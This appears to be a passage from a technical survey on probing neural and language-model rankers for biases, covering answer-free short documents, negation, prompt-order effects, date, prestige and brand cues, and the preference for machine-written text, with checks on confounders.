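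Goyal and colleagues found that rewriting achieved that reduction by making the score differences more variable, which lowers t even if the average preference for short documents is unchanged. Adding a generated passage to the query reduced t by only about 30 per cent, but they attribute this to a weaker link between the scores and the features under test, which is closer to what someone trying to remove a bias would want.

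### A short document without the answer

Fayyaz and colleagues then tested whether several of these preferences combined could outweigh the presence of the answer. One query is for the publisher of the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. The first document repeats the game's title twice and adds a sentence about its mixed reviews. The second names Ubisoft as the game's publisher, but places this between two copies of the same four sentences about Isa, a town in Nigeria.

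Only the second document answers the question. These are the shares of the 250 pairs in which each retriever scored the document with the answer higher:

| Retriever | Chose the answer |
| --- | --- |
| Contriever | 0.4% |
| RetroMAE, trained on MS MARCO | 0.4% |
| Contriever, trained on MS MARCO | 0.8% |
| Dragon RoBERTa | 0.8% |
| Dragon+ | 1.2% |
| COCO-DR | 2.4% |
| ColBERTv2 | 7.6% |
| ReasonIR-8B | 8.0% |

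In this contrast, the presence of the answer clearly counted for far less than the other differences between the documents combined, but it is hard to say which of those differences mattered. The first document is shorter, names the game earlier and repeats its title. The second is mostly about a Nigerian town, and none of the five separate tests included text from an unrelated article. A retriever that compresses the second document into one vector could reasonably represent it as a document about Isa.

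The percentages are not error rates for ordinary search, where few pages have an answer in the middle of a repeated description of something else. When Fayyaz and colleagues had six of these retrievers search 105,925 documents from the same source, they found between 53 and 63 per cent of the relevant documents within the top ten. COCO-DR had the lowest result, although it was the best of the six in the combined test, so a retriever that does badly on such pairs isn't necessarily worse than others in a normal search.

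Some evidence suggests that the separate preferences also matter outside the constructed pairs. Fayyaz and colleagues examined 60 retrieval failures and linked 33 to long documents, 19 to a missing answer, 11 to literal name matching, 6 to repetition and 2 to position, with some failures in more than one group. These findings, which they call preliminary, suggest that length is a common problem and position a rare one. The t-statistics alone could not show how common each problem is.

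The combined test is more informative about deliberate manipulation, because an attacker can write an unnatural document. Fayyaz and colleagues added a false answer to the short document, and five of the six retrievers ranked it higher in all 250 pairs. GPT-4o answered 93.6 per cent of questions correctly when given the document with the true answer, but did worse with the one with the false answer than with no document. The study did not include cross-encoders, which might correct some of these errors when used to rerank results, provided that the retriever returned the right document.

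### Negation

The probes so far use one query per pair, so a ranker can do well or badly simply because it favours one of the documents whatever the query. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) avoids this by giving each pair two queries with opposite correct choices. Its pairs come from the reading-comprehension dataset CondaQA, and each combines a paragraph containing a negation with a version in which people had removed the negation or changed what it applied to. According to one document in a pair, steel replaced nickel in coins except in the United States and Canada; according to the other, it did so throughout those countries and elsewhere in the Americas.

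Crowdworkers then wrote a query for each paragraph. In this example, one query asked which countries did not replace nickel and the other asked which did. Each query had to fit only one of the two paragraphs and could not use a word found in just one of them. Without the second rule, a ranker could have succeeded by matching words.

A pair counts as correct only if the ranker chooses the right paragraph for both queries, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. A ranker that ignores the negation and picks the same paragraph twice scores zero, which is why many models scored well below chance. Weller and colleagues found that models rarely reversed both choices, so the low scores don't mean that they were systematically choosing the wrong paragraphs. In every example they sampled from ColBERT, none of the document words it matched to the query were negation words.

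In *Reproducing NevIR*, van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) repeated most of the tests and got results within 0.3 points of the originals. They also tested newer models. The table gives the lowest and highest paired accuracy, in per cent, for each type.

| Type of ranker | Models from the 2023 study | Models added in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense retrievers | 6.8 to 11.1 | 6.8 to 39.0 |
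| ColBERT | 13.0 to 19.7 | none |
| Cross-encoders | 22.4 to 50.6 | 31.6 to 65.2 |
| LLM rerankers that read both paragraphs together | none | 11.4 to 77.3 |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored highest, with 77.3 per cent, followed by GPT-4o with 70.1. In *Rank1*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained rerankers to write out their reasoning about each passage before judging it. These rerankers judge one passage at a time, as most cross-encoders do, and the largest matched GPT-4o's score.

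Newer or larger models were not always better. RankLlama, with 7 billion parameters, scored 31.6 per cent, while a T5 cross-encoder from the original study, with 223 million parameters, scored 34.9 per cent. The best cross-encoder, from the company Jina, scored 65.2 per cent with only 278 million parameters. Van den Elsen and colleagues suspect that its training data contained more or better examples of negation, but they could not check.

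Training on NevIR quickly raises a model's score on it. The same T5 cross-encoder went from 34.9 to about 71 per cent, but lost some accuracy on MS MARCO. To find out whether such models had learned negation more generally, van den Elsen and colleagues tested them on ExcluIR, a set of queries that exclude something, such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" The T5 cross-encoder improved on both datasets. A dense retriever, ColBERT and an LLM reranker improved only on NevIR, so they had probably learned something specific to its pairs. The effect of training on NevIR also complicates the comparison over time, because the dataset has been public since 2023 and newer models may have been trained on it.

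It is also unclear what score a perfect ranker would get. The usual human figure of 100 per cent comes from three people who each judged the same ten pairs. Bian and colleagues had 76 of the queries reviewed again, and the review found no clear preference in 19 cases and left four more unresolved. In the 52 cases where there was a preference that could be compared with the official answer, the two disagreed five times. If the main test set has similar problems, some of the gap between o3-mini's score and 100 per cent is due to the questions rather than the model.

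## Probing language models that return only an ordering

The effect score is the difference between two scores, but a language model prompted to rerank a list often returns no scores. It takes the query and all the candidates in one prompt and returns text such as "[4] > [2] > [1] > [3]". This ordering doesn't show how large the gap is between passages 4 and 2, so there is no score difference to compare with δ.

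When passages share a prompt, editing one can affect how the model treats all of them, whereas a cross-encoder's scores for the other passages would not change. The order of the passages in the prompt may also influence the result. If the model runs behind a commercial API, the same request can produce different answers, and the provider can change or withdraw the model during a study.

Some systems do return numbers. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, read the probability that a model gave to each candidate's label, so identical input always produced an identical ranking. But scores can tie, and the rule a program uses to order tied candidates can then produce what looks like position bias in the model. When Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, had GPT-5.4 score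 the candidates in a shared prompt, nearly half of all pairs tied. A second model then gave an answer after reading the top five. Shuffling the candidates changed that answer 9.4 per cent of the time when the program broke ties without regard to input order, and 20.0 per cent of the time when it left tied candidates in input order.

### Building a comparison from ranked lists

Suppose a researcher again wants to know whether one more mention of "tulips" raises a passage's position. The researcher fixes a list of five passages and changes only one, the target. In half the calls the target ends with the added sentence about tulips, and in the other half it ends with the control sentence about carrots. The outcome is the difference in the target's rank between the two versions.

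The target passage must be able to move up or down the ranking, and one that already comes first cannot rise. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) ran a trial and chose the page whose average rank was closest to third out of five.

Both versions should also appear in every position equally often. Here are some invented ranks:

| Target's position in the prompt | Rank with the carrot sentence | Rank with the tulip sentence |
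| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |

The average rank is 2.6 with the carrot sentence and 2.0 with the tulip sentence, a gain of 0.6 places. A researcher who tested the carrot version only in fifth position and the tulip version only in second would have reported a gain of four places, most of it due to position. Rotating the list one step at a time puts every passage in every position after five calls. But it mostly keeps the same neighbours together, so it's better to rotate several differently shuffled lists.

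A win rate is an alternative to the average rank. Bito and colleagues define it for candidates i and j over M rankings as

$$q(i,j)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[\,i \text{ ranks above } j \text{ in ranking } t\,]$$

If there are no ties, 2q − 1 is the effect score with every win counted. The two measures are closely related, since a passage's rank is one plus the number of passages above it:

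$$\text{average rank of } i = 1+\sum_{j\neq i}\bigl(1-q(i,j)\bigr)$$

In the example, the target gained 0.6 places in a list with four rivals, so the tulip sentence raised the target's chance of ranking above each rival by an average of 15 percentage points. Dividing the gain by the number of rivals helps when comparing studies with lists of different lengths.

A researcher can also put both versions in one list and count how often each ranks higher. This comparison is more direct, but putting two nearly identical passages in one prompt may draw the model's attention to the difference between them. If each version is listed first in half the prompts, a model that always chose the first one would produce a win rate of exactly 0.5, so it helps to report the results for each order separately.

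In place of δ, the researcher needs to know how much the ranking changes when the text stays the same, and can measure this by repeating some calls unchanged. In 20 independent calls, one version would have to win at least 15 times for an ordinary two-sided test at the 5 per cent level to reject the hypothesis that both versions are equally likely to win. Making more calls gives a more precise result for one query, but the researcher has to test more queries to draw a general conclusion.

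### Recording the model and the request

A probe of a commercial model describes one version during one period. Frohmann and colleagues report using the 5 March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 and making their evaluation calls between June and August. They could not set the temperature, which controls how random the output is. A record of a probe should also include the full prompt and the raw responses. *RankLLM*, a reranking toolkit by Sharifymoghaddam, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), has a module for analysing both, partly because models behind APIs can behave inconsistently.

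Software between the researcher and the model can alter the experiment. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026), a comparison of commercial rerankers, found that Google's API sorts answer labels alphabetically before the model receives them. This would put passage p10 before p2 and undo any balancing of positions. Labels of equal length, such as p02 and p10, avoid the problem. Some models also leave passages out of their answers. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that reranking programs commonly append these passages in their original order. Counting such cases separately keeps them from inflating the apparent effect of position.

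If an edit makes a model more likely to refuse, dropping the refused calls leaves the versions with and without the edit with different sets of queries. In *Decision Models as Rerankers*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused 19 of 300 queries about scientific claims in one request format and none in two others, and retrying never helped.

### How much the order of the prompt matters

Qiao and colleagues took the top 20 passages for each of a set of MS MARCO queries and placed the relevant one at each of the 20 positions in turn. Three existing rerankers, RankZephyr, FIRST and ListT5, ranked less accurately when it came late. In the data used to train such models, relevant passages tend to come early. The researchers then trained a model with passages spread evenly over the positions and a loss function that corrected for position. Its accuracy hardly varied with the position of the relevant passage,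 which suggests that the existing models learn their sensitivity to position partly from their training data. However, the new model did worse than RankZephyr when the relevant passage was among the first three.

Average accuracy can hide much of this. Shuffling the candidates lowered RankZephyr's average nDCG@10 on ten test sets from 51.1 to 49.8, though its score on TREC 2019 rose slightly. Completely reversing their order is more damaging, and *ResRank* (2026) reports that it lowered its model's score by more than six points on average.

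The direction of the effect also depends on the model. Bito and colleagues tested a small Llama model, without training for the task, on lists of recommended films. Films near the beginning of the prompt were less likely to reach its top five than those near the end. Researchers therefore cannot correct for position by assuming that coming first is an advantage.

To measure how far two complete rankings agree, researchers often use Kendall's τ. If C is the number of document pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D the number they put in opposite orders, then for n documents without ties

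$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. The share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

Bito and colleagues gave three language models 20 shuffled versions of each list of 25 films or books. The average τ between rankings from the same model ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, so 15 to 21 per cent of pairs of items changed order between two shuffles. Since the models gave identical rankings for identical input, the order of items in the prompt caused all of these changes. A method meant to correct position bias evened out the chance of reaching the top five across input positions, but the τ between its own rankings was only 0.12 in the same setting. Rankings can therefore be very unstable even when input position has no average effect.

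Frohmann and colleagues found large differences in stability between rerankers of almost equal accuracy. They trained Qwen3-4B in five ways, and the resulting versions scored within 0.010 nDCG@10 of each other. For each version, they recorded which passages scored above a cut-off in each of ten shuffles. They measured the overlap between these sets with the Jaccard index, which is the number of passages two sets share divided by the number of distinct passages across both. The index averaged 0.66 for the least stable version and 0.84 for the most stable.

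Using the input order can help a reranker, because a search engine's first-stage results usually have the better passages near the top. *Decision Models as Rerankers* tested Perplexity's Decider v1.3 on long German documents cut to their first 1,024 tokens, which often removed the answer. Shuffling the candidates lowered its average nDCG@10 from 0.525 to 0.505, so the original order had helped somewhat. Balanced orders are still the right choice for isolating the effect of a text property. A separate run in the usual first-stage order shows whether the model's preference for that property persists when it can also use the order.

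### Testing dates, prestige and brands

Several recent studies change a cue that accompanies a text but not the text itself. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (a different team from the one behind the 2004 axioms), tested publication dates. Seven language models from 2023 and 2024 reranked 100 passages for each of 129 TREC queries. The researchers then added a date to every passage, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the bottom one, and had each model rank them again. The top ten became newer with every model, by an average of 0.8 to 4.8 years.

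This is weaker evidence of a preference for new content than it seems. The original top ten had the ten oldest dates, so any change in its membership, even a random one, would make it newer. The last ten places had the newest dates, so they could only become older, and they did. Since one place corresponds to one year, the largest shift means that the passages in the new top ten had originally ranked about 10th on average instead of 5.5th. Fang and colleagues report no run with the same date on every passage. Repeating the test with the newest date on the first passage would also help, because random movement would then make the top ten older.

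Their second test is more convincing. They had four of the models choose between passages with the same relevance grade, then repeated the choice with the preferred passage dated 1980 and the other dated 2025. The models reversed between 8.9 per cent (Qwen2.5-72B) and 25.2 per cent (Llama 3 8B) of their choices. The passages kept their places in the prompt, so position cannot explain the reversals. However, adding any dates might change a close choice. Giving the newer date to the passage already preferred would show how often that happens.

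*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether signs of academic prestige affect which papers language models choose. For each of 250 queries, eight models each chose one of ten computer-science papers, given their titles, abstracts, venues, citation counts and author details. When prestigious and obscure papers swapped venues, citation counts and author details but kept their titles and abstracts, 39.2 per cent of the choices changed. Inflating those details for mid-ranking papers changed 21.7 per cent of the choices, and 68.2 per cent of those changes favoured the paper with more apparent prestige.

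The models ran with their default random sampling, so some choices would probably have changed even with the same prompt. Jinadu and colleagues report no repeats of the unchanged prompt to measure this. Random changes should roughly cancel out in the totals, though, and the swap clearly affected those. Papers from the most prestigious group received 52.1 per cent of recommendations with their real details and 32.5 per cent after the swap. The inflated details had a much smaller effect on the totals, raising the share for mid-ranking papers from 20.8 to 22.8 per cent.

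This experiment also shows why asking a model for its reasons cannot replace a behavioural probe. An instruction to judge only the abstract reduced mentions of prestige in the models' explanations from 31.6 to 7.6 per cent, but it reduced the share of choices that changed with the swap only from 44.2 to 31.4 per cent.

The brand experiment by Monaco and colleagues comes closest to the design described above. It used 24 Italian shopping questions, each with five product pages, and four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The researchers changed the names on one page and kept the rest of its text the same. They ran each comparison in ten balanced orders, twice per order.

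The page's average rank was 3.21 with its real brand and product names and 3.65 with invented ones, a drop of 0.44 places (95 per cent interval 0.23 to 0.69). By the formula above, the real names raised the page's chance of outranking each rival by about 11 percentage points.

Further versions narrowed down the cause. Replacing only the product name with an invented one lowered the page by 0.14 places, and then replacing the real brand with an invented one lowered it by another 0.30. When the page carried the name of another real brand, the test detected no extra benefit from a famous brand over a lesser-known one, but the page with the lesser-known brand still ranked 0.19 places above one with an invented brand. The models therefore seem to favour names they recognise. Even with the names removed, the models could identify the brand from the remaining text in 38 per cent of attempts, but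 this was unrelated to the size of the effect.

### Comparing a ranking with a known policy

All these tests change a property that someone chose in advance. Comparing a model's rankings with those of a known method can reveal differences that nobody thought to test for. It can also capture properties of a whole selection of documents, such as how much they repeat each other.

In *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools*, Arat and Sefer (2026) made this comparison with 345 groups of eight news articles, each group gathered by an editor on one topic. The query was the first sentence of the editor's summary. They cut each article to 600 characters, gave the model all eight in shuffled order, and told it to rank them by relevance alone.

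One reference method was BM25. The other was maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which builds a list one document at a time and penalises repetition. If S is the set of documents already chosen, it next picks the document d with the highest value of

$$\lambda\,\text{rel}(d)-(1-\lambda)\max_{s\in S}\text{sim}(d,s)$$

Arat and Sefer included MMR to test whether language models also produce varied rankings. They computed it with BM25 for relevance, the Jaccard index of the documents' words for similarity, and λ = 0.7.

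In the table, coverage is the share of the query's content words found in the selected documents, and redundancy is the average word overlap between those documents.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ with BM25 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| τ with MMR | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Jaccard overlap with BM25's top three | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Coverage in top three, minus BM25's | −0.090 | −0.057 | −0.050 |
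| Redundancy in top five, minus BM25's | −0.009 | −0.004 | +0.004 |
| Redundancy in top five, minus random order's | +0.010 | +0.015 | +0.023 |

GPT-5-mini put about 70 per cent of document pairs in the same order as BM25, and Llama about 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. If two sets of three documents are drawn at random from eight, their expected Jaccard overlap is 0.26. All three models therefore agreed with BM25 more than chance would predict, but their rankings still differed considerably from BM25's. Their lower coverage is less informative, because BM25 ranks documents by the same words that coverage counts.

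Arat and Sefer conclude that Llama implicitly favours variety in larger selections, while GPT-5-mini selects more repetitive documents. Measuring similarity with a neural model instead of word overlap gave the same pattern. Yet Llama's top five were more repetitive than a random selection. A ranker that copied BM25 for half of the groups and ordered the rest at random would also be more repetitive than random order by about 0.010, without any preference for variety. Llama agreed least with BM25 and covered the fewest query words, so its lower redundancy could come from noisier rankings. Averaging its rankings over many shuffles would help to test this, but the study used one shuffled order and one prompt.

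A low τ with BM25 doesn't show how a model does rank, because ranking by meaning, by position in the prompt or partly at random would all lower the agreement. The two reference methods were also too similar to tell apart, since each model agreed almost equally with both. A τ of 1 is probably an unrealistic ceiling, because in experiments by Bito and colleagues the same Qwen model agreed with itself at only 0.58 to 0.62 across shuffles. Those lists were longer and contained films or books, but the result suggests comparing Qwen's 0.33 with its own consistency on the news articles.

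In a separate test, Arat and Sefer used 123 TREC queries with 100 passages each. A small cross-encoder and GPT-5.4-mini both ranked well: 69 and 74 per cent of their top-three passages, respectively, were relevant. TREC's relevance grades are a safer measure than a language model's, because *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) reports that language models used as judges favour rankers built on language models. Although the cross-encoder and GPT-5.4-mini were similarly accurate, their top threes had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, or roughly one shared passage. The overlap between BM25 and MMR was 0.82.

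The overlap between the cross-encoder and GPT-5.4-mini could be small even if both rank passages by the same properties. Arat and Sefer kept only queries with at least five highly relevant passages, so many different top threes could be equally good. If a query had ten equally relevant passages, two perfect rankers that each picked three of them at random would have an expected overlap of 0.20. To find a systematic difference, a researcher could collect the pairs of passages that the two rankers order differently, look for a property that distinguishes the passages each ranker places higher, and then change that property in new passages.

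## Checking that a probe measures what it claims to

An effect score shows that a ranker treated two sets of texts differently, but further checks are needed to show that the property named in the probe caused the difference. It makes sense to check the pairs first, because testing more collections or retraining the ranker is pointless if the pairs are faulty.

### What else differs between the texts

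BM25's formula can't measure how simple or neutral a sentence is, but in two of ABNIRML's style probes it tended to rank the edited sentences higher. It scored +0.13 for sentences that crowdworkers had simplified and +0.31 for sentences that Wikipedia editors had made more neutral. MacAvaney and colleagues attribute both results mainly to the edited sentences being shorter.

Suppose the average text has 50 words, and an editor cuts a sentence from 25 words to 20 by deleting loaded adjectives. If the query word occurs once in each version, the BM25 multiplier rises from 1.26 to 1.33. Length is a confounder here because it varies along with the property under test and also affects the score.

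BM25 therefore serves as a negative control in these probes, because any clear preference it shows must come from some other difference between the texts. Length may not explain the neural rankers' results, though. ColBERT's +0.13 for neutral text could come from length, neutrality or both. T5-large scored −0.13 for simplified text, which rules out a preference for short text but not a preference for long text. To separate the effects of length and neutrality, a researcher could keep only pairs of equal length, or delete the same number of neutral words from another copy and see whether its score rises as much.

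### A preference for machine-written text

A well-studied case shows how many explanations one preference can have. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, had Llama 2 and ChatGPT rewrite passages by people. The models never saw the search queries, so they could not tailor a passage to one. The researchers put originals and rewrites into one collection and had each ranker order them. They computed an accuracy measure M twice, first counting only the originals as relevant and then only the rewrites, and took the relative difference:

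$$\text{Relative }\Delta=\frac{M_{\text{human}}-M_{\text{LLM}}}{\tfrac12\,(M_{\text{human}}+M_{\text{LLM}})}\times 100\%$$

This can range from −200 to +200 per cent, and a negative value means the rewrites ranked higher. The results are for the top-ranked document on SciFact, a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts with 300 test queries. MiniLM and monoT5 are cross-encoders that reranked BM25's results, and the other neural models are dense retrievers.

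| Ranker | Llama 2 rewrites | ChatGPT rewrites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | +23.9 | 0.0 |
| ANCE | −47.0 | −31.4 |
| TAS-B | −45.3 | −22.1 |
| Contriever, trained on MS MARCO | −25.5 | −31.6 |
| MiniLM | −42.2 | −64.4 |
| monoT5 | −67.3 | −59.4 |

The relative measure makes the gaps look large. ANCE's score of −47.0 means that it put a relevant rewrite first for 24.7 per cent of queries and a relevant original first for 15.3 per cent. Over the top five results, its score was only −14.2, because a longer list has room for both versions.

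BM25 favoured the originals or neither version, so the neural rankers' preference can't come from simple word matching. BM25's preference varied with the model that wrote the text. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) tries to explain such variation by differences in word distribution between human and machine text.

### Whether the two versions are equally relevant

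A model would be right to rank the rewrites higher if they answered the queries better. Dai and colleagues therefore showed annotators 50 queries from each of their two collections, each with an original and its rewrite, without saying which was which. At least three annotators judged each case. By majority vote, they found the two versions equally relevant in all 50 cases from SciFact and in 49 of the 50 from the other collection.

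This is good evidence against a large difference in relevance, but the sample was small. Finding no differences in 50 cases is compatible with a true rate of difference of up to about 6 per cent. The annotators, who were the researchers and their colleagues, could choose only "human", "LLM" or "equal", so they may have marked slight differences as "equal".

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used human judgements more directly. The researchers altered the tone or gender in descriptions of patients and tested whether language models changed their medical recommendations. Doctors judged the original and altered versions, and no doctor saw two versions of the same case. The researchers then repeated the analysis on only those cases where the doctors' majority recommendation had stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's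 by 13.0. The doctors' accuracy barely changed on these cases, largely because of how the researchers selected them.

Gourabathina and colleagues warn that two descriptions may not be equivalent even if they lead to the same yes-or-no recommendation. The same applies to coarse relevance grades. Assessors could instead grade each version on a fine scale without seeing the other, and the researcher could report the effect score with and without the pairs whose grades differ. This check is especially useful for automatic edits, such as the dictionary synonyms that Penha and colleagues found unreliable.

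### Length as an explanation

Llama 2's rewrites were shorter than the originals, and Fayyaz and colleagues had found that dense retrievers favour short documents, so length could have explained the preference for the rewrites. But the neural rankers also preferred ChatGPT's rewrites of SciFact, which averaged 204 words against 202 for the originals.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested length on a larger scale, with 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. Its measure, ΔNDSR@5, is the share of the top five places held by human texts minus the share held by machine texts, with higher places counting for more. If the two kinds alternate and a machine text comes first, the result is −0.28.

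The five retrievers trained mainly on queries with labelled relevant passages favoured machine text in all 70 combinations of retriever and dataset. The researchers then had another model produce rewrites 3 to 45 per cent longer than the originals. The same retrievers still favoured machine text in 64 of the 70 combinations, but the average preference shrank from about −0.10 to −0.05.

Huang and colleagues conclude that length affects the strength of the preference but does not explain its direction. The control doesn't isolate length completely, because the longer rewrites were generated by Qwen2.5-7B instead of Llama 2 and with a different instruction. Some of the fall could be due to Qwen's style.

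### Perplexity as an explanation

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(d)=\exp\left(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid\text{context})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Most language models compute each token's probability from the preceding tokens, while BERT uses all the other tokens. Dai and colleagues found that machine rewrites had lower perplexity than the originals under BERT, and suggested that such text is easier for neural rankers to match with a query.

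In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) tried to show that perplexity causes the preference. They had Llama 2 rewrite texts at different temperatures, because a higher temperature makes the model's word choices more random, which raises perplexity. As the average perplexity rose, the average score ANCE gave the texts fell, with correlations below −0.8 on three datasets. But each point in those correlations is an average over many texts, and temperature also changes the wording in other ways.

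They also used an instrumental variable, a method from economics. It uses something that affects the supposed cause but has no other route to the outcome. Their instrument was the source of the text, human or machine. They predicted perplexity from the source, and then the ranker's score from the predicted perplexity. With only two sources, the estimate reduces to a ratio:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{\text{mean score of rewrites}-\text{mean score of originals}}{\text{mean perplexity of rewrites}-\text{mean perplexity of originals}}$$

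Suppose the rewrites score 5.5 on average and the originals 5.0, with average perplexities of 20 and 30. The estimated effect of perplexity is then −0.05 points per unit. But if the rewrites average 180 words and the originals 200, the same calculation gives an "effect of length" of −0.025 points per word, and it would give a similar result for any other property that differs between the sources. The method identifies the effect of perplexity only if source affects the score through perplexity alone, and the length experiment gives a reason to doubt that.

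Wang and colleagues subtracted the estimated effect of perplexity from the rankers' scores. On one dataset, this moved ANCE's Relative Δ for the top three results from −1.57 to +26.26, a clear preference for human text. On another, it moved TAS-B's from −73.36 to −37.42, leaving about half of its preference for machine-generated text. Both values should have ended near zero if perplexity had the same effect everywhere and nothing else mattered.

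*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* tests whether lower perplexity explains the bias by comparing the two versions in each pair. It measures perplexity with the retriever's own encoder and counts how often the version with lower perplexity also gets the higher score. This happened about half the time, as it would by chance. For Contriever on SciFact, the rate was 42.2 per cent before training on MS MARCO and 46.1 per cent after. One weakness is that the word-prediction layer used to measure perplexity came from the original BERT and may not suit an encoder changed by further training.

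Huang and colleagues found correlations of −0.033 to −0.021 between perplexity and score across 57.6 million query–passage pairs. These are statistically significant but explain at most about 0.1 per cent of the variation in score. Because the correlations are across passages on different topics, they do not rule out a larger effect between two versions of the same passage. Perplexity may play some role, but the evidence does not support treating it as the main cause.

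### Training as an explanation

Comparing the same encoder before and after training tests whether a preference for machine text comes from the base model. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Contriever's Relative Δ on SciFact fell from +19.9 before training on MS MARCO to −25.5 after it, where negative scores favour machine text. Seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset favoured machine text after training, but in three of the eight, training moved the result towards human text. One final score, −75.9, came from a retriever so inaccurate that the score is based on about 20 queries favouring machine text and 9 favouring human text.

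The larger comparison by Huang and colleagues gives clearer results. Training three encoders on MS MARCO moved 34 of 42 results towards machine text. The researchers propose that this shift comes from a difference between the passages used in training. A retriever learns to score passages that people labelled relevant above other passages. In MS MARCO, the labelled passages tend to have lower perplexity and slightly rarer words than the rest of the collection, and machine text differs from human text in the same way. A retriever that learns to recognise this style will therefore also favour machine text.

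To test this, they changed only the negatives:

| Source of the negatives | Average ΔNDSR@5 |
| --- | --- |
| Passages labelled relevant to other queries | −0.023 |
| The same kind of passages, chosen by BM25 for similarity to the query | −0.023 |
| Passages labelled relevant to other queries, plus one search result from the whole collection | −0.097 |
| Search results from the whole collection only | −0.109 |

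The second row is the most useful control. BM25 chose negatives from the labelled pool that resemble the query, which makes them harder to tell from the right answer, yet the preference remained weak. The difference in style between the two pools therefore explains the stronger preference in the last two rows better than difficulty does. The researchers still describe training as a plausible contributor and not the only cause, because changing the negatives also changes how many are actually relevant.

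Results from Natural Questions show how much the details of training matter. A retriever trained only on that dataset had an average ΔNDSR@5 of −0.263, one of the strongest preferences for machine text in these studies. But *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* reports that four encoders trained on human text from a version of the same dataset all favoured human text when tested on that dataset. A different choice of negative training examples might explain the opposite results.

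### Unnatural inputs

Ordinary training data contains few passages with randomly shuffled words or pages whose full text is repeated. A ranker's response to such text may therefore reveal little about its behaviour in normal use. MacAvaney and colleagues acknowledge that their edited documents may not resemble those seen in practice. Disagreement between results on artificial and natural pairs is a warning sign. For example, DistilBERT had low scores for repeated pages, but neural rankers tended to favour the longer passage in ABNIRML's pairs matched on overlap.

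One reply is that deployed rankers also process odd text. Web pages contain broken tables, menus and lists of keywords, and some people write pages to mislead search engines. Balog and colleagues cite studies in which neural rankers were vulnerable to stuffed keywords and inserted content. They also cite estimates that language models had helped write up to 24 per cent of the text in corporate press releases by late 2024, so machine-written text is hardly an artificial input.

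The reply is convincing for edits that resemble text found in actual documents. Repeating a query word imitates a common form of spam, but randomly moving prepositions produces text that few documents contain. The response to such an edit is still a real property of the ranker, but it is doubtful that the ranker responds to ordinary documents in the same way.

Natural edits, which people made for reasons unrelated to the probe, help to test this assumption. Shuffling words affected T5-large far more than the human corrections in JFLEG did. The model favoured well-formed English in both cases, but the shuffling result greatly exaggerates how much ordinary errors matter. Natural edits are less controlled, because an editor may change several things at once, as the Wikipedia corrections showed. An interpretation is safer when artificial and natural edits agree in direction than when it rests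 on only one of them.

### Testing on another collection

With term frequency held equal, EPIC's preference score for longer passages was −0.15 on TREC DL 2019 and +0.25 on ANTIQUE, whose questions often call for an explanation. A researcher using only one of these collections would have reported a clear preference in one direction.

The other probes by MacAvaney and colleagues are evidence against the explanation that longer answers are simply more relevant on ANTIQUE. When the passages had equal relevance grades instead of equal term frequency, EPIC still scored −0.08 on TREC and +0.22 on ANTIQUE. The change between datasets also differed by ranker. With term frequency held equal, VBERT scored −0.09 on TREC and −0.13 on ANTIQUE, while T5-large scored −0.00 and +0.19.

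Averaging the two collections would hide the problem. Pooling all of EPIC's pairs gives −0.12, because TREC supplied over ten times as many as the other collection, while weighting the collections equally gives +0.05. It is better to report both scores and limit the claim to the kinds of query and passage tested. Dividing each collection by question type and checking whether the sign changes within it may reveal the cause.

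### Testing several trained copies

Five copies of VBERT that differed only in their random seed scored between −0.33 and +0.31 on the stopword and punctuation probe. The probe used more than 9,000 pairs, enough to estimate one copy's score to within about ±0.02 if the pairs were independent. But using more pairs reduces uncertainty only about the copy being tested. For a claim about BERT cross-encoders in general, the sample is five trained models.

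The standard deviation across the five copies was 0.24 on this probe. By the usual formula, this gives a 95 per cent margin of error of about ±0.30 for the average copy, and reducing the margin to ±0.10 would take around 25 copies. Most probes vary less. MacAvaney and colleagues report these typical standard deviations over five copies of each ranker:

| Type of probe | VBERT | EPIC |
| --- | --- | --- |
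| Measure-and-match | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Text-manipulation | 0.112 | 0.171 |
| Dataset-transfer | 0.095 | 0.089 |

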